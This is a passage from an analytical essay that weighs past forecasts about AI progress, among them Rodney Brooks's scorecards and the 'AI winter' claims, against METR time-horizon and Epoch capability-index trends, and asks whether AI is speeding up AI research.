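Brooks's predictions held up well, but it is easy to be right that something won't happen before a certain year if nobody is trying to do it. He raised this problem himself in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* (Brooks, 2022). Nobody was building the special motorway lanes and car parks he had expected for driverless cars, and he asked whether he deserved any credit for saying they would take a while.

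The robot predictions are better evidence, because companies have been trying hard to build such robots. Brooks says that by mid-2026 nobody had solidly demonstrated a robot that could do even one of the elder-care tasks, such as getting a person out of bed. He also says that progress on robot hands had been very slow and that learning methods had failed to speed it up. He runs a robot company, so he has expert knowledge and a stake in the matter. If he is right, progress after 2018 was very uneven, with huge gains in text and code but small ones in machines that handle objects.

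Brooks correctly predicted that the popular press would run stories saying the era of deep learning was over, but those stories were wrong, since large language models are themselves deep networks. In January 2021 he counted the prediction as fulfilled, citing an article in The Economist headlined "An understanding of AI's limitations is starting to sink in". An article about limitations isn't quite an announcement that an era is over. A stronger example is Mind Matters (2019), which said that researchers at that year's NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had "admitted that the end is near".

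### Was the next big thing "beyond deep learning"?

Brooks predicted that a generally agreed "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that somebody would already be working on it in 2018, with papers already published. In January 2024 he named "ChatGPT and friends" as the "indisputable next big thing". The paper that introduced the Transformer had appeared in June 2017, consistent with his prediction about existing papers. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) accepted this as a success. In a passage quoted on the blog New Savanna (2024), Brooks claimed victory but admitted that he was "a little lucky" with the dates.

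He had set himself a harder test two years earlier. In January 2022 he listed three candidates for the next big thing:

- Transformers.
- Foundation models, which are large trained models that developers adapt to particular uses.
- Unsupervised learning, which needs no labelled examples.

They all seemed to him like derivatives of deep learning. If the field produced nothing else, he wrote, he would be "terribly disappointed" and would probably have to give himself a bad grade. ChatGPT is a Transformer and a foundation model, trained mostly on unlabelled text. The prediction failed by his 2022 standard but succeeded by his 2024 one.

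The stricter standard seems right, because the prediction included the words "beyond deep learning". Brooks holds other people to their wording. In 2021 he refused to count Waymo's taxis in Arizona as driverless, even with nobody in the driver's seat, because people were overseeing them remotely. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) also describes language models as built on the same sorts of networks as before, with many more layers. In his 2018 list, Brooks also predicted that people would put forward many candidates before 2023 and that none of them would pan out. But people were already putting forward Transformers and foundation models when he wrote his 2022 scorecard.

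He was right about when the public would take notice, and right that the key idea already existed. This is impressive because he admits he had no idea it would be language models and had later guessed at a mixture of neural networks and symbolic AI. But his prediction doesn't support the view that progress in deep learning was about to stop.

Brooks now expects deep learning to last. He notes that training a leading model costs billions of dollars and that its weights fill more than a terabyte of memory, so anyone who finds a cheaper kind of network stands to make a fortune. He expects several promising candidates by 2036 but no clear winner, and thinks replacing the current approach will take much longer.

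Brooks made his worst forecast, which isn't in the table, in his January 2021 scorecard. He endorsed a comparison of GPT-3 to a ouija board and wrote that its random rants would not let it "be part of any serious product". A reader asked in the comments that he address how Transformers improve with scale and how GPT-3 could do arithmetic without being trained specifically to do so. ChatGPT appeared less than two years later, and by 2026 Brooks was praising the "real progress" of coding assistants built on language models. He had also doubted that people would look back on 2020 as a great year for AI. That year's advances included GPT-3 and AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, whose developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

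### The winter that didn't come

An AI winter is a collapse in funding and interest, like that of the 1970s. Piekniewski (2018) announced a new one on 28 May in *AI winter is well on its way*. VentureBeat's republished version, *the ai winter is well on its way*, argues that leading researchers had gone quiet since programs effectively solved the ImageNet challenge. For example, Andrew Ng tweeted 0.80 times a day in 2016 but only 0.26 times a day in the first months of 2018.

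Tweets are a poor measure of a field's health. In the same figures, Ng's tweeting rate fell from 0.61 in 2014 to 0.32 in 2015, just before his busiest year. In *AI winter*, a follow-up that October, Piekniewski (2018) noted that nearly a quarter of a million people had viewed the first post, and took this almost as proof that something was going on. The views did show that many people doubted the hype, but hype can be excessive while the technology is still improving quickly.

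The pessimists had a much better case on self-driving cars. Popular Science reported in 2018 that General Motors was aiming for a fully autonomous car in 2019 and Ford in 2021, and that both dates looked doubtful. In January 2022 Brooks checked 23 such predictions by industry leaders and found that none of the 17 whose dates had passed had come true. The pessimists were right about the product that was supposed to prove the technology's worth, but wrong when they treated it as representative of everything deep learning could do.

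Researchers at the 2019 NeurIPS conference had better reasons for doubt than a fall in the number of tweets. Mind Matters quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google comparing the field to "the dog who caught the car", because deep learning had quickly overcome some old challenges but did not seem well suited to many that remained. Yoshua Bengio complained that machines learned "in a very narrow way", so a program with superhuman skill at one video game could not play any other. Language models have weakened Bengio's objection considerably, because one model can attempt almost any task a user can describe.

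Around the start of 2025, Marcus reviewed his predictions about the technical and economic limits of generative AI (models that produce text, pictures or video) and judged that they had "largely been on target". He also said he was "flat out wrong about investors", since he had not been sure that OpenAI would raise another large funding round, let alone at a valuation of more than $150 billion.

Marcus has a point about the limits, and an example from Brooks shows the shallow grasp he wrote about in 2018. Brooks describes asking ChatGPT how to adapt a program to Apple's M1 chips. It gave him detailed instructions, but several of the functions it named did not exist, though their names were plausible. But Marcus's mistake about investors matters more for his forecast that deep learning would hit a wall than his review suggests. Much of the progress came from growing compute, so anyone forecasting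 a slowdown had to be right about whether investors would keep paying for it. They paid for models with well-known flaws, and the models improved.

### New events, or the same trend?

Brooks could reasonably argue that language models don't refute him. As early as 1988, he wrote that intelligence has no single key and that AI would advance through bursts of excitement followed by "more modest real successes". He also allowed for further isolated events, and the Transformer and reasoning models could be two of them. Lee could make a similar argument, because the Transformer was already a year old when he declared the age of discovery over, so everything built on it could count as implementation.

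But a theory that allows for a new event at any time is hard to refute. Three kinds of evidence could make it easier to test.

Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest that laboratories would not have got nearly as far by keeping LSTMs and buying more compute. This supports treating the Transformer as a separate event, but the finding relies on a long extrapolation from small models. Nobody has trained an LSTM at the scale of a modern language model.

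If each technique gave one burst of progress and then ran out, progress should have flattened before the next technique arrived. ImageNet progress did slow in 2016 and 2017. But speech recognition and translation were still improving steadily when the Transformer appeared, and language models improved every few years from 2018 onwards without a long pause. This looks more like overlapping S-curves than isolated bursts.

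The last test is whether people could predict the gains. If progress follows an established trend, we should be able to forecast how good next year's best model will be, even if nobody knows how it will work. People who extrapolated the trend have done well since 2019, and their most conspicuous error was to underestimate the gains.

### METR's time horizons

The best-known example is METR's series of time horizons, the length of software tasks that models complete successfully half the time. In 2025, METR estimated that the horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about an hour. At that pace, the best model of February 2026 should have had a horizon of a little over three hours, but Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, had one of about 12 hours.

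METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and later readings, including one by the UK AI Security Institute, give about four months. The difference is larger than it sounds:

| Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|
| 207 days | 3.4-fold |
| 4 months | 8-fold |
| 89 days | 17-fold |

These results are strong evidence against Ge and colleagues' S-curve, which had its midpoint in June 2025. A logistic curve can at most double after its midpoint. GPT-5 came out two months later with a horizon of 214 minutes, so a curve passing through its result would have a ceiling of at most about seven hours. Opus 4.6 passed that ceiling within six months. Their version with two techniques, whose second midpoint came a year later, leaves more room for growth.

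The horizons also have serious limits. METR revised its method in March 2026, which cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. It now calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable, because it has too few tasks that long, and Claude Mythos Preview had already reached "at least 16 hours" that spring. So the series can no longer show whether growth is speeding up or slowing down. It also covers only software tasks and uses a 50% success rate, which would be unacceptable in most jobs.

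Part of the faster growth since 2024 could also come from the scale. Between 2023 and early 2025, the best models passed through the range from 2 to 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises, so rapid growth there would take little improvement in the models. But that can't explain the rise from one hour to twelve over the following year.

### Epoch's index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks, so that it can keep rising after models have nearly solved any one of them. It gives every model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D, and fits them so that a model's expected score is:

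score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here, a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. As scores on easier benchmarks approach the maximum, harder benchmarks become the better measure of progress.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of roughly 8 points a year. The best score has since stayed close to the faster trend, rising from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

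So the index has risen in two roughly straight lines, while METR's time horizon has grown exponentially. Both can reflect the same progress, because in the formula each extra point adds the same amount to a model's log-odds on a given benchmark. A straight line on the index therefore means the odds of a right answer grow exponentially. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the index rose by 24 points and the time horizon grew about 61-fold.

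Both series grew faster from 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived. This is a trend break in the terms used for the boom. The faster growth may be temporary, because reasoning training was new and laboratories could scale it up quickly from a small base, much as they had with deep learning after 2012.

Neither series measures the boom itself. Extending METR's 207-day doubling time back from GPT-4 to AlexNet would give AlexNet a time horizon of less than a thousandth of a second, which is meaningless for a network that could only label photographs. The two series can show that AI progress did not fade away after 2018, but not whether it was faster or slower than between 2012 and 2018, because nobody has measured the systems of both periods on the same scale.

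### Doubts about the present pace

In his January 2025 scorecard, Brooks applied his old charge of exponentialism to language models. He wrote that developers had seen performance improve greatly when they went from small networks to large ones, and had assumed that even larger ones would bring similar gains. He thought this was probably wrong. Over the next year, models made some of the fastest gains on record, but much of the improvement came from reasoning training and better use of tools, so he may still have been right about size alone. A year after the scorecard, he argued that more training doesn't necessarily make models better, and that the real progress came from surrounding them with software that checks and restricts what they do.

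Brooks also distinguishes the speed of research from the speed at which new technology changes the economy. In summer 2026 he wrote that reshaping the world's economy takes decades, "essentially a human lifetime". Fast-rising test scores don't contradict this, but they make it a weaker argument against rapid progress in AI itself, because AI can improve much faster than its use spreads.

Other sceptics look at the trend directly. The philosopher Toby Ord, who has written a series on AI and compute, expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+". Epoch AI expects training runs to stop getting longer around then, which could slow the growth of compute. Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), reads the results on OpenAI's own research tasks as flat. If he is right, AI isn't yet improving at the work that matters most for a lasting acceleration.

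### Is AI speeding up AI research?

AI laboratories report that their models do a rapidly growing share of the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May 2026, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. In September Anthropic added that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Both figures come from Anthropic, which used its own models to make the ratings behind the second.

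Outside evidence is more mixed. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) gave agents the questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%.

A gap like that is what Chollet's argument about bottlenecks would predict. If AI makes a share s of the work f times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the whole job speeds up by:

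1/((1 − s) + s/f)

If coding takes 40% of a research project and AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the whole project goes only 1.56 times as fast. Even instant coding would raise this to 1.67. To get a tenfold speed-up, AI would have to take over at least 90% of the work, including choosing the questions and judging the answers.

The Epoch index gives a rough check on the result. If AI were already making research much more productive, the best scores should be rising faster than their trend since 2024. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra they rose by about 16 points a year, hardly more than the 15 that Epoch had measured before. But ideas may be getting harder to find, as they did for computer chips, and in that case AI's help could be why the scores haven't slowed. Telling these two explanations apart would require comparing research groups with and without AI assistance, and few groups at the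 frontier now work without it.
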